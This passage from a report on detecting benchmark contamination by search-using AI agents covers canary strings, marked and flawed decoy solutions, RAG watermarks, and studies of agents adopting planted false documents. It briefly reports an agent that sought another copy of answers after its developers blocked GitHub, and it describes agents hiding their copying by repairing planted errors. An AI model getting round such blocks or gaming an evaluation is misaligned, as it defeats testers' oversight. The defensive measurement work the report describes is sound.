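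Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain. According to the follow-up, Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that it does filter by canary. The follow-up does not include a guess about how the string got in. The string may have come from a page that printed it in an altered form, such as with a line break in the middle, which a simple search would miss, but this is speculation that only Anthropic could check.

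### What counts as a match: AgentFairBench's rule

A model may reproduce a canary with a digit wrong or a space added, so an auditor needs a rule for near misses. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed one. The benchmark tests whether agents make different decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients when only the names change. The first version, from June 2026, named a canary but did not explain how the maintainers would decide that a submission contained it. A later revision added a two-stage rule, which a program applies to every string in the submitted records.

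The first stage searches for an exact match to the canary, ignoring case and treating any run of spaces as a single space.

The second stage looks for near matches. The program slides a window as long as the canary, 28 characters, along the text and gives each position a similarity score:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(w, t)}{\max(|w|, |t|)}$$

Here $w$ is the text in the window, $t$ is the canary, and $|w|$ and $|t|$ are their lengths. The Levenshtein distance $\mathrm{lev}(w,t)$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn $w$ into $t$. The program flags the submission if any window scores 0.85 or more. With 28 characters, four edits give a score of 0.857 and five give 0.821, so a window with up to four edits is still flagged.

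Morla and colleagues tried the rule on 528 strings that models had written without having seen the canary. It flagged none, and the highest similarity was 0.308, far below the threshold. They also calculated the chance of the canary appearing at any given position in random text as $16^{-28}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{-34}$.

That second figure is too reassuring, because it is based on all 28 characters being random. The first 22 are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, which a model that knows how canaries are usually named could guess. Only the last six are arbitrary. If they are hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing all six is about 1 in 17 million, but the second stage allows four errors. A guess that gets the first 22 right therefore needs only two of the last six, which happens by chance about 5% of the time.

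Morla and colleagues say the measured rate on the 528 strings is the one to trust. However, none of those strings came from a model trying to recall a canary, so they don't test this kind of guess. Replacing the six characters with a full version-4 identifier would remove the problem, even with the same tolerance for errors.

The canary in AgentFairBench is also meant to distinguish ordinary contamination from a leak of the private test set. The benchmark has a public set of profiles for development and a private set for official scores. The canary appears in the public code repository and on every private profile. It is absent from the public profiles according to the sections that describe the canary, but present in both sets according to an earlier passage. Morla and colleagues reason that a model that reproduces the string may have trained on the public repository, but that if its developer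 never had access to the repository, the private set must have leaked.

An auditor could rarely prove that a developer had no access to a public repository. The paper also prints the canary, so a model could learn it from there. Using two canaries would work much better, one in the public files and another only on the private profiles. A model that reproduced the second must have got it from the private set or from someone who had seen it.

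The rule also has little text to search. The records in AgentFairBench contain an agent's decision and its score for each profile, but no free text, so a model that had memorised the canary would have almost nowhere to write it. Morla and colleagues call the check "a tripwire, not a contamination test", and point out that a submitter could trigger it by pasting the repository into a prompt.

### How far the practice has spread

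The sources disagree about how widely benchmark makers have taken up canaries. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says that the idea caught on. Braun, writing in August 2026, says that it has not spread, and notes that there is no canary in ARC, HellaSwag, MATH or MMLU. These are widely used tests of school science, common sense, competition mathematics and general knowledge. (This ARC is unrelated to the visual puzzles that GPT-4-base recalled.)

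Both can be right, because all four of Braun's examples came out before BIG-bench, when there was no canary practice to copy. Adding a canary now would do nothing about the copies already in circulation. Braun says that canaries in general work well, but only if somebody plans for them before publication. The four examples show that much of the field still depends on unmarked tests, but they don't show whether newer benchmarks include canaries, and neither source gives a count.

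Some new benchmarks carry canaries, usually alongside other protections. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, puts one on every question. A program generates the 1,200 official test questions from a secret key when the test is run, and no public file of them exists. If the questions leak, a new key will produce a new set. *MedPhysBench* also publishes a hash of the test set, a short code computed from its contents, so that anyone who later sees the questions can confirm that nobody has swapped them.

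Against an agent with web access, the secret key is a better defence than the canary. The agent can find the public development questions of *MedPhysBench* online, along with their canary, but it cannot look up the answers to unpublished questions.

### Why agents leave the string behind

A canary string is unlikely to reveal that an agent copied a solution during a test. Suppose a page has the canary at the top, followed by the task and then the tester's program for solving it. An agent copying the program has no reason to include the canary. If the task is a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, which leaves no room for a canary.

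The string may not reach the model, since a tool that summarises the harbour page would probably describe the method and omit the random digits. Many of the copies that agents find, such as the medical questions on exam-preparation sites, never had a canary.

The likelihood ratio shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose that one copying agent in 1,000 carelessly includes the canary, and that agents which do not copy never do. A match would then be extremely strong evidence that the agent had seen the page. But the likelihood ratio for finding no match is

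$$\frac{P(\text{no match} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{no match} \mid \text{not copied})} = \frac{0.999}{1} = 0.999$$

This is so close to 1 that the tester learns almost nothing from a clean answer, and nearly all answers will be clean. Doing better requires a mark inside the solution, which is the idea behind marked decoys.

The rare canary match would also need checking. Gemini 3 Pro can recite BIG-bench's canary without searching, so finding that string in its work would not show that it had opened a BIG-bench page during the test. Testers who want to use a canary with agents that search should generate a new one that no existing model can have learned.

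Angulo and colleagues make the same distinction in their system for reporting contamination. One of their worked examples lists a canary among the controls against test items entering the training data. For answers acquired during a run, it lists a disabled network and a review of the transcripts instead.

### Using canaries to filter and search what agents read

Canaries are more useful for checking an agent's inputs than its outputs. No published study appears to have tested them as a filter on search results, so the argument for using them this way is based on how the tools work.

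Such a filter would sit between the agent and the web. When the agent opens a page, the filter downloads it, searches the full text for known canaries, and withholds the page if it finds one. It has to search the page before anything shortens or summarises it, and also check search snippets, since a snippet can contain the answer.

This would be more selective than blocking all of Hugging Face, as Han and colleagues did. A canary filter would catch a marked file on any site, including a copy posted the day before. It would also block articles that only quote the canary, but an agent meant to solve the task itself loses little by missing those.

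The filter would still miss unmarked copies, as filters on training data do. Agents that can run commands can also download a compressed archive, in which the canary is unreadable until they unpack it, so the filter would have to inspect files as the agent opens them, as well as the pages its browser loads. An agent that finds one page withheld may look for another copy, as Poolside's agent did when its developers blocked GitHub. The filter would reduce exposure to published answers, but the tester would still need to read the logs.

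If the software saves everything that the agent's tools return, the tester can search the logs of thousands of runs for the canary string and list those in which a marked page reached the agent. The search is quick and needs no language model to judge the results. AgentFairBench's two-stage rule would suit this job better than its original one, because saved pages contain plenty of text and the second stage can handle a stray line break. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose putting canaries in everything an agent might read, which would extend the method to local files.

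Canary strings are more informative if each document has its own. *MedPhysBench* uses one string for all its questions, so a hit in a log would identify the benchmark but not the question. With a separate string for each question in each place it is published, the tester could see that an agent had opened the harbour solution on a particular site, and at which step. Extra strings are easy to generate, but the benchmark's makers would need to record where each one went. They would also need to put a shared string on every document, since a developer is unlikely to add thousands of separate ones to a training filter.

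As with any log, a hit shows only that the page reached the agent. The tester still has to compare what the agent wrote before and after that step.

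## Correct solutions that carry a unique mark

An agent that copies a solution has no reason to copy the canary string above it. A marked decoy avoids this problem by putting the distinctive material inside a correct solution, so an agent that pastes the solution into its own work also copies the mark.

### Fictitious listings and an irrelevant theorem

Publishers used this trick long before AI agents existed. Mapmakers drew fictitious streets, and directory publishers listed fictitious people, so that they could recognise a competitor's copy.

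A well-known example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its listings to Feist, which was compiling a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway, after paying staff to check 4,935 of them and look for extra details such as street addresses. Still, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to detect copying.

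The other 1,305 identical listings are weak evidence of copying by themselves, because any accurate directory would give the same name, town and number for the same subscriber. A compiler working independently would be very unlikely to produce the four fictitious ones. Feist's checkers also missed those four, so a copier who edits the material does not always remove the marks.

Rural still lost the case. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts' judgment for Rural because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which copyright does not protect. A mark can show that someone copied, but the rules determine whether the copying was wrong.

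*Math TA posted false solution online to catch students* (The Daily Princetonian, 2020) describes a more recent case in a linear algebra course at Princeton. A teaching assistant posted a homework solution on Slader, an answer site that the course had forbidden. The solution cited a theorem unrelated to the problem. It was also wrong, so it was not strictly a marked decoy, but the theorem served as a mark. The newspaper learned of 21 students whom the instructors suspected of copying the solution. For 17 of them, the instructors had noted no concerns about any other problem.

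The instructors flagged students for citing out-of-place theorems, but also for writing that "the eigenvalues are orthogonal". That phrase was weaker evidence of copying than it looked. Eigenvalues are numbers, so they can't be orthogonal, but eigenvectors can, and a student who mixed up the two words could have written the phrase without visiting Slader. To judge how much weight to give it, the instructors would have needed to know how often students make that mistake on their own.

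One accused student also pointed out that the course allowed collaboration, so someone could have heard the answer from a friend. A mark shows that a solution came from the decoy, but whoever submitted it may not have opened the page. An agent could pick up a mark from a repost or another agent's log.

According to the head instructor, the assistant chose an obviously irrelevant theorem to show that anyone who reproduced it had not read the solution carefully. The obvious irrelevance strengthens the accusation but lets careful copiers escape. To catch them, a tester needs marks that look reasonable on inspection.

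The Markup's *A Network of Fake Test Answer Sites Is Trying to Incriminate Students* describes a different kind of trap, run by the exam-monitoring company Honorlock. Its sites list exam questions without answers and record what visitors click and type, so they detect visitors looking for answers, not copying them. One academic compared this to a teacher who puts the answer key on every desk and punishes students for glancing at it. Applied to agents, the comparison raises a measurement problem as well as a fairness problem. If nobody else has published a solution to the task, a decoy measures how often the agent copies when it can, but not how often it would find something to copy in ordinary use.

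### Where a mark can sit

Almost any part of a solution can carry a mark, but some parts are more likely to survive when an agent reworks the solution. No published study appears to have measured how often agents that copy a program keep each kind of mark, so the ranking below, from most to least durable, is a judgment based on what each kind of reworking has to preserve. The examples use the harbour task, which is to find the fewest berths needed so that no ship has to wait. "Translation" means into another human or programming language.

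| Mark | Example | After summarising | After translation | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but valid algorithm | Counting handovers of berths between ships | Usually survives | Survives | Usually survives |
| Invented term | Calling the method a "Varrow tally" | Survives if it names the method | Survives | Survives in explanations, often not in code |
| Constant that the program needs | Multiplying every time by 417 to encode it | Often lost | Survives | May survive |
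| Order of steps | Working backwards from December to January | Sometimes survives | Survives | Often lost |
| Unneeded lemma | Proving that the answer is the same with time reversed, then never using the result | Usually lost | Survives | Usually lost |
| Names in code | Calling the running count "gulls" | Lost | Usually survives | Usually lost |

The algorithm in the top row is correct but roundabout. Each time a ship takes over a berth that an earlier ship has left, the harbour needs one fewer berth. The program finds the largest number of handovers and subtracts it from the number of ships. With 100 ships and at most 88 handovers, the harbour needs 12 berths. Most programmers would sort the times and keep a running count instead. A summary of the page would probably describe the handovers, because they are the whole method.

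Marks last longer when the solution depends on them. The original harbour decoy added 417 to every time for no reason, so an agent that tidied the program would delete that step. The tester could instead have the program turn each arrival or departure into a single number by multiplying its time by 417 and adding 1 if it is an arrival. Sorting these numbers puts the events in order, and a remainder of 1 after dividing by 417 identifies an arrival. The program needs a multiplier, so the agent cannot just delete 417, although it could replace it with any other whole number above 1.

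The most durable marks aren't always the most distinctive. The handovers are hard to remove from the harbour solution, but there are only a few sensible ways to solve that problem, and a solver who likes graph theory might think of handovers unaided. The multiplier is more distinctive because it has thousands of possible values, but an agent can change it without touching anything else. A decoy with both kinds of mark is more likely to leave some trace in a copy.

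Invented terms are useful when the agent has to explain its solution, because they have no synonyms and translators tend to leave them unchanged. They can also appear in the agent's later searches. On his personal website, Krausz recalls a homework problem with an invented name, something like "The Glorblar Problem". Searching for the name led to a page with the problem and a correct solution. The name served as bait for searchers, but it couldn't mark copied solutions because it was part of the question and honest students would have used it too. To work as a mark, a term must appear only in the published solution.

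### How often marks match by chance

A decoy full of strange choices may look suspicious, so a tester might prefer a larger number of ordinary ones. Suppose the harbour program contains ten choices, each of which 30% of solvers would make. If the choices are independent, the chance that a solver who has not seen the decoy makes all ten is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.0000059$$

or about 6 in a million. This is a tempting calculation, but real choices are rarely independent. The correct formula is

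$$P(c_1, \dots, c_{10}) = P(c_1)\,P(c_2 \mid c_1) \cdots P(c_{10} \mid c_1, \dots, c_9)$$

where each $c_i$ is one of the choices and each factor is the chance of making that choice given all the earlier ones. Someone who has made the first nine may be very likely to make the tenth, because all ten belong to a style that they learned from one textbook.

Even a small group of such solvers can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that 5% of solvers share a style and make each choice 90% of the time, while the other 95% make each choice about 27% of the time. Each choice still has an overall frequency of 30%, so a tester who measured the choices one at a time would not detect the group. But 35% of the group ($0.9^{10}$) will make all ten choices. They make up 1.7% of all solvers, so a chance match is about 3,000 times as likely as the tester would calculate by multiplying the ten frequencies.

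If the agent under test belongs to that group, the right figure is 35%, not 1.7%. Different runs of one language model share many habits, so the tester should measure the baseline by running the same agent with search on and the decoy blocked, and counting how often the whole set of choices appears. A baseline from human programmers or a different model could be very different.

The solvers in this measurement must not have seen the decoy, because any copies would make the mark look like a common choice. The easiest way to be sure is to measure before publishing the decoy. Even then, confirming a rate of 6 in a million by counting would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

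The tester can avoid the problem of solvers' habits by choosing the marks at random. Suppose each of the ten choices has two equally valid options, and the tester flips a coin to pick between them. An agent that has not seen the decoy has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten in a given run, however strongly its choices are correlated, because they cannot depend on the coin flips. Eighteen flips would lower the chance to less than 4 in a million.

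This guarantee covers a single run. The same coin flips apply to every run, so if they happened to produce the style the agent normally uses, many runs would match. Blocked runs are still worth doing because they would reveal such a coincidence.

### Statistical watermarks in retrieved documents

The best evidence on whether random marks survive in a language model's output comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system looks up passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a model to write an answer. Document owners who want to know whether somebody else's system contains their work can usually see only its answers, like a tester who sees an agent's solution but not its log.

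Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Ward*, had a language model reword each document with a slight bias in its choice of words. At each step, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software makes the green ones more likely. A reader sees normal prose. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a RAG system's answers and compute

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

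where $g$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the total number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the share that would be green in unmarked text. The score $z$ measures how far the count exceeds its expected value, in standard deviations.

Jovanović and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.25 and required a score of 4. In one 400-token answer, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, and a score of 4 would require about 135. In 100 such answers, about 10,000 tokens would be green by chance, and a score of 4 would require only about 350 more, which raises the share of green tokens by less than one percentage point. Pooling many answers can therefore reveal a trace too weak to detect in any single answer.

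In tests with 200 marked documents and one question about each, the method made no errors on three older models (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B), whether or not the collection contained the marked documents. It was less accurate with very few questions, but 80 questions were enough for perfect accuracy in every setting. It also made no errors when software prevented the model from repeating any ten consecutive tokens from its sources. Most of these tests assumed that the system always retrieved the right document, but the results held up with a real retriever, which found the right one 93.6% of the time.

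Two points from Jovanović and colleagues' work also apply to marked decoys. They counted each repeated short sequence of tokens only once, because a phrase that recurs in every answer adds no new evidence after its first appearance. They also found that questions based on the watermarked text greatly increased false positives, since the model could pick up the watermark from the question. A tester should therefore keep the mark out of the task description.

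Watermarks based on word choice need text that can be worded in different ways. *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the rewording method on forum posts about the mathematical software Mathematica, which are hard to reword without changing their meaning. At a 1% false positive rate, the method detected the collection only 4.9% of the time after ten questions.

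Their alternative leaves the real documents unchanged and adds fictional ones that a watermarked model writes from scratch. At the same false-positive rate, this reached 100% detection after 10 questions on the Mathematica posts and after 12 on a medical collection, where rewording reached 79.2%. A tester can't easily do the same for the harbour program. The explanation around the code could carry a watermark, but an agent that submits only code would omit it, and the code itself probably allows even less variation than the Mathematica posts.

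Other methods mark the content instead of the wording. *SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds short passages about things that do not exist, such as a drug named Xylophine-9. To test a system, the owner asks it about the drug, and a language model judges whether the answer agrees with the invented facts. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) marks both content and wording by inserting items of knowledge into a document and then rewriting it with a bias towards green tokens.

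Kwok and colleagues measured the baseline rate by asking several unmarked systems 200 questions each. At most 1% of the answers matched the invented facts. They ran the same test for RAG-WM, an earlier method that invents connections between real things, such as a claim that aspirin treats diabetes. Its baseline rate reached 29% on a collection of financial documents, because real names appear together for ordinary reasons.

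The baseline determines how many questions the owner has to ask. Kwok and colleagues assumed a baseline of 2% for their own method, which uses invented names, and 30% for RAG-WM, which uses real ones. They counted a result as a detection only if its probability by chance was below 1%. Two matches out of two are enough with invented names ($0.02^2 = 0.0004$), but real names require at least four questions, since three out of three is still too likely by chance ($0.3^3 = 0.027$). When limited to two questions, Kwok and colleagues' method detected the marked collection in 80–86% of trials, depending on the model, while RAG-WM never could.

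*Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed test of deliberate rewriting. It places a watermark in the meaning of the text, as measured by embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare what passages mean. A language model writes many paraphrases of each sentence, and the software selects those whose embeddings lean towards a secret direction. An auditor later checks whether the system's answers lean the same way.

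The method detected the marked documents in all 30 audits, each with 80 answers. It still did so after GPT-4o paraphrased every answer with instructions to remove distinctive phrasing. When GPT-4o shortened the answers to a quarter of their length, detection fell to 24 of 30. The watermark was still there, but often too little text was left to test. Lowering the minimum amount of text required for a test from 25 matched passages to 10 raised the false-positive rate to 61%.

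These results are encouraging for marks that survive paraphrase, but the tests used questions aimed at the marked documents, and the answers were prose. Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues say that their method is not designed for source code, where a paraphrase may change what the program does. A single harbour program is also far shorter than the pooled answers in these tests. A tester could pool the programs from many runs to show that the agent often copies, but would still need a distinctive mark, such as an unusual constant, to show that a particular run copied.

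### A different mark for each copy

Testers can learn which copy an agent used by giving each copy a different mark. The harbour program might multiply by 417 on the tester's page, by 583 on a programming forum and by 761 in a code repository. If the agent's program multiplies by 583, it probably derives from the forum copy.

RAG researchers have tested this idea with separate secret keys. Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues gave each of six document providers its own set of secret directions. The system's answers typically drew on four or five providers at once, but every audit detected the correct provider, and none misidentified another. Kwok and colleagues propose giving each customer a different selection of invented facts, so that a leaked collection can be traced to whoever leaked it.

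On the open web, the mark shows where the text originated, not which page the agent opened. If someone reposts the forum copy on a blog and the agent reads the blog, its program will still contain 583. Identifying the page requires a log, or a test that controls how the page can be reached, as Reddit and Cloudflare have tried. An agent that opens two copies may also notice that they differ in only one number and replace it.

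The tester can also create extra marks and keep them private, to check how often marks appear by chance. Suppose the tester draws 100 multipliers at random, publishes three and keeps 97 private. An agent cannot have copied a private multiplier, so any that appear in its programs are chance matches. If the programs repeatedly contain the published multiplier 583 but none of the 97 private ones, chance is a poor explanation. Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues made a similar check by testing answers with the wrong key, and the scores stayed near zero.

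## Solutions with a planted error

An agent that copies a flawed decoy submits work that contains an error the tester chose in advance. A shared error is much better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, because solvers who get a task right all reach the same answer, while those who get it wrong make many different mistakes.

As in the harbour example, a correct answer that 90% of independent solvers reach has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Suppose instead that the published solution contains an error that 0.5% of independent solvers make, and that a copier repeats it 60% of the time. The ratio is then 0.6 / 0.005, or 120. Copiers repeat the error less reliably than a correct answer, but independent solvers match it 180 times less often. These figures are invented, but research on cheating in exams supports the principle that shared errors are stronger evidence of copying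 than shared correct answers.

### Identical wrong answers in exams

According to the student news outlet BG Falcon Media, the earliest known statistical test for cheating dates from 1927, when an instructor counted the wrong answers that four suspects had in common on a 149-item test. Counting their right answers would have been less useful because, as *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams* points out, two top students may hand in identical papers by getting everything right.

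Clipfile's *Cheating* (2006) describes how two academics, Harpp and Hogan, investigated two students suspected of copying. For every possible pair of students, their program compared the number of identical wrong answers with the number of questions the pair had answered differently. Eighteen students stood out, including the two suspects. Seating charts showed that every suspect pair had sat together.

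Harpp and Hogan also proposed a simple index, which the testing company Assessment Systems explains:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{questions that both students got wrong with the same answer}}{\text{questions that both students got wrong}}$$

If two students both missed five questions and chose the same wrong option on four of them, the index is 0.8. Harpp and Hogan flagged pairs at 0.75 or above, because pairs below that level turned out not to have sat next to each other.

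Levitt and Lin (2015), in *Catching Cheating Students*, compared matching right and wrong answers on a 50-question midterm taken by 242 students in a science course. Neighbours shared 1.1 more wrong answers than other pairs and 1.2 more right ones. The extra wrong answers are easier to notice because the average pair shared only 2.34, whereas with average scores around 80%, a pair would share about 32 right answers by chance. Among the 0.1% of pairs with the most unexpected matching errors, neighbours appeared about 62 times as often as chance would predict. Matching right answers added little to the list of suspects.

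Students who sit together may also study together, which could give them the same misconceptions. Levitt and Lin tested this at the final exam by letting students choose seats, recording the choices, and then moving everyone at random. Pairs who had chosen to sit together shared no more wrong answers than expected, but they shared somewhat more right answers, which may have come from studying together.

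This result is only partly reassuring for tests of agents, because two runs of one model have more in common than two friends who studied together. The tester still needs blocked runs to measure the baseline.

A wrong answer also has to be unpopular to be informative. Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, gives the probability that two students match on a question by chance as

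$$m = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\sum_t w_t^2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their chances of getting it right and $w_t$ is the share of wrong answers that go to wrong option $t$. Suppose both students have an 80% chance of being right. They will both be right 64% of the time. If four wrong options are equally popular, they will share a wrong answer only 1% of the time. But if one tempting option attracts 90% of the wrong answers, that rises to about 3.3%.

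### A professor's false answer key

The closest human precedent for a flawed decoy is a trap Garret Merriam set for his ethics students at Sacramento State University. Daily Nous' *Am I the unethical one?* (2023) reports that he found one of his old exams on the study site Quizlet, had it removed, and uploaded a version with wrong answers. Most of those answers were obviously wrong to anyone who had paid attention in class. The next final shared 45 questions with the planted version.

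Nearly every student matched at least a few of the planted answers. Merriam therefore set a threshold of 19 matches, which he calculated would occur by coincidence about once in 100 cases. Of his 96 students, 40 reached that threshold, and one of them matched 40 of the 45 answers. About two thirds of the accused soon confessed.

Merriam's figures are consistent with a one-in-four chance of matching each planted answer, which assumes a student who got every question wrong and picked at random from the four wrong options. Honest students who knew the material would match far less often, so the threshold was probably lenient. It would be too harsh if several of the planted answers were common mistakes. Merriam could have checked this by counting how often earlier classes had chosen the same wrong answers.

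He also needed 45 questions because a single multiple-choice answer carries little information. A tester with only one task and one program needs an error far rarer than a wrong answer on a multiple-choice exam.

### Three ways to build in an error

The table applies three designs to the harbour task. In the first two, the agent receives a list of ships and has to calculate the number of berths. In the third, it has to write a program.

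| Design | Example | What the tester observes | How to score it | What could be mistaken for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | The ships need 12 berths, but the page gives 17 | The submitted number | Exact match with 17 | A common mistake that also gives 17, or a guess |
| Right answer, faulty step | The page gives 12, but claims that the busiest moment always comes when the longest-staying ship arrives | The written working | A grader looks for that claim without knowing which runs had access to the decoy | The same false claim, learned from a textbook or in training |
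| Code with a rare failure | The program passes the visible tests but miscounts when a ship stays unusually long | The program's output on inputs chosen by the tester | The same wrong output as the decoy, and correct output on nearby inputs | An ordinary bug that affects the same inputs |

A wrong final answer is the easiest design to use and requires no access to the agent's log or working. Luo and Peng used it in their sham condition, where a planted sentence named the wrong person or place. But a berth count has few plausible values, so an agent that miscounts may get 17 by accident. An answer with five or six digits, such as the total minutes all the ships spent in port, would be safer.

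The advantage of the faulty step is that checking the final answer doesn't reveal it. The claim about the longest-staying ship is false in general, since two short visits may overlap long after that ship has left, but it can happen to hold for the ships on the list. An agent that works out the answer and gets 12 has no reason to distrust the page. However, the test works only if the agent shows its working, so an agent that copies just the number goes undetected. Grading is also harder, because the agent may restate the claim in other words. Mohl and colleagues' experience with language models as auditors suggests that people should check a sample of the grades.

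The flaw is in how the code behaves, so it can survive changes that would destroy most marks. If an agent renames every variable or translates the program from Python to Rust, the program will still fail on the same input. A script can score the program without human judgment by running it and comparing the outputs. The tester still has to confirm that the program fails in the same way as the decoy, because an unrelated bug could also make it fail on long visits.

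### Choosing the error

The planted error should be one that solvers rarely make on their own. The tester can start by listing the obvious mistakes, such as mishandling a ship that arrives just as another leaves, and working out the answer each would give. The planted error should produce none of these answers. Running the agent without access to the decoy will reveal mistakes the tester did not think of. If the planted error never appears in 600 such runs, the agent probably makes it on its own less than 0.5% of the time.

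It also helps to search the web for the error before publishing it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), a study of how false claims spread among agents, describes a similar precaution. Before using 540 fabricated claims on a simulated web, the researchers checked that none of the 1,618 background pages mentioned the invented entities.

The wording of the task can also prompt an error. If all the sample ships stay for less than a day, some solvers will assume that every ship does, and their programs may fail on any visit of 1,440 minutes or more. A decoy with this planted error would then match programs by agents that had never seen it.

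People other than the tested agent may use the decoy, so the planted error should do little damage. That rules out security holes and errors in drug doses or structural calculations. A miscount of berths in an invented harbour is a better choice.

Finally, the error has to look plausible enough for an agent to keep. This conflicts with the need for rarity, since most plausible mistakes are common. The flawed harbour program from the start of the report ignores any ship that stays for exactly 417 minutes. That error is certainly rare, but a capable agent would probably delete the line that skips those ships. A planted error, like a durable mark, should therefore be part of something the program needs.

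It is hard to guess how plausible a planted error should be, so a tester could try several levels. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* used fabricated claims in four grades, from highly plausible to impossible, on subjects including mathematics and computing. Decoys graded the same way would show how implausible an error can be before agents stop copying it.

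### From a correct program to a flawed one

The correct version of the new harbour program packs each ship's visit into a single number. It multiplies the arrival time, in minutes, by a constant $K$ and adds the length of the stay. Sorting these numbers puts the ships in order of arrival. Dividing a number by $K$ recovers the arrival time as the quotient and the stay as the remainder.

```python
from heapq import heappush, heappop

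K = 600_011  # larger than any stay

def berths(visits):
    packed = sorted(a * K + (d - a) for a, d in visits)
    in_port, most = [], 0
    for p in packed:
        arrival, stay = divmod(p, K)
        while in_port and in_port[0] <= arrival:
            heappop(in_port)
        heappush(in_port, arrival + stay)
        most = max(most, len(in_port))
    return most
```

The list `in_port` holds the departure times of the ships now in the harbour. At each arrival, the program removes the ships that have left, adds the new one and records the largest number of ships in the harbour so far. This works because the remainder equals the stay whenever the stay is shorter than $K$. A year has at most 527,040 minutes, so $K = 600{,}011$ is always large enough.

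To make the flawed version, the tester changes $K$ to 4,177 and leaves everything else alone, including the comment. The program is still correct for any ship that stays less than 4,177 minutes (just under three days). It passes all the visible tests if they contain only visits of up to two days.

Now suppose that a ship arrives at minute 1,000 and stays for 4,237 minutes. The program packs the visit as

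$$1{,}000 \times 4{,}177 + 4{,}237 = 4{,}181{,}237 = 1{,}001 \times 4{,}177 + 60$$

and unpacks it as a ship that arrives at minute 1,001 and stays for an hour. If a second ship is in port from minute 2,000 to minute 3,000, the harbour needs two berths. The flawed program returns one, because it has already freed the first ship's berth.

The length of stay at which the program first fails also identifies the constant. The tester runs the agent's program on two ships, one arriving at minute 0 and the other in port from minute 2,000 to minute 3,000. The flawed program correctly returns 2 if the first ship stays for 4,176 minutes, but returns 1 if it stays for 4,177. An independent solver might also pack visits this way and choose too small a constant, but a constant of 1,000 or 10,000 would put the first failure at a different length. A program that switches from right to wrong at exactly 4,177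 minutes almost certainly derives from the decoy, even if the agent has rewritten the code beyond recognition.

### When the agent repairs the error

The main weakness of a flawed decoy is that an able agent may find the error and fix it. The agent could write a slow but simple program that counts the ships in port at every minute of the year, then compare its output with the decoy's on random inputs. The two are likely to disagree once an input includes overlapping visits, one of which lasts four days. If the agent then raises $K$, it can submit a correct program copied almost entirely from the web, and a test that checks only for the error will not detect the copying.

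The strength of a clean result as evidence against copying therefore depends on how often copiers repeat the error. In the earlier example, a copier repeats it 60% of the time, and 0.5% of independent solvers make it. The likelihood ratio for finding no error is 0.4 / 0.995, or about 0.4, so a clean program is moderate evidence against copying. If copiers repeat the error only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.995, or about 0.95, and a clean program is almost no evidence.

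Repair also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents each copy the decoy in half of their runs. The weaker agent keeps the error in 80% of its copies and the stronger one in 10%, so the error appears in 40% of the weaker agent's programs and 5% of the stronger agent's. A tester who took these as rates of copying would wrongly conclude that the weaker agent copies eight times as often.

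### How readily models accept wrong content

Several studies have measured how often models accept false statements from sources provided to them or planted in their search results, but no published study appears to have measured how often search-using agents repair flawed programs they find on the web.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which wrong or misleading text overrode what models already knew. Those models were doing short question-answering and fact-checking tasks, not conducting long searches of their own. Luo and Peng's small models, also from 2024, show the same weakness.

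Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested agents that could search without limit. They generated 15,476 articles about invented companies, court cases and events, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. In half the runs, they put one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 barely searched more with the false article present, averaging 6.6 tool calls instead of 6.5. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

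These models are now dated, and they could detect the error only by comparing sources, because nobody can work out the verdict in an invented court case by reasoning. An agent with the harbour program can run it, so it has a better chance of finding the flaw. The fall in accuracy also overstates how often the agents adopted the false article's answer if some of their wrong answers were different.

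Zhu and colleagues used newer models and counted adoption directly. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They inserted these into the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three different models. A report counted as adoption only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

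None of the reports reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. The zero baseline is ideal for a test, and the result suggests that a specific false statement can be rare without exposure and common with it. More documents made little difference, and adoption peaked at 61.0% with three. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files while it also searched the web, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

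Presentation mattered more than quantity. Adoption averaged 61.0% when the document looked like a research paper and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. Documents from high-authority institutions led to adoption in 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for low-authority ones. An agent may therefore be more likely to adopt a flawed program from a carefully documented repository than from a forum post, although nobody has tested this with code.

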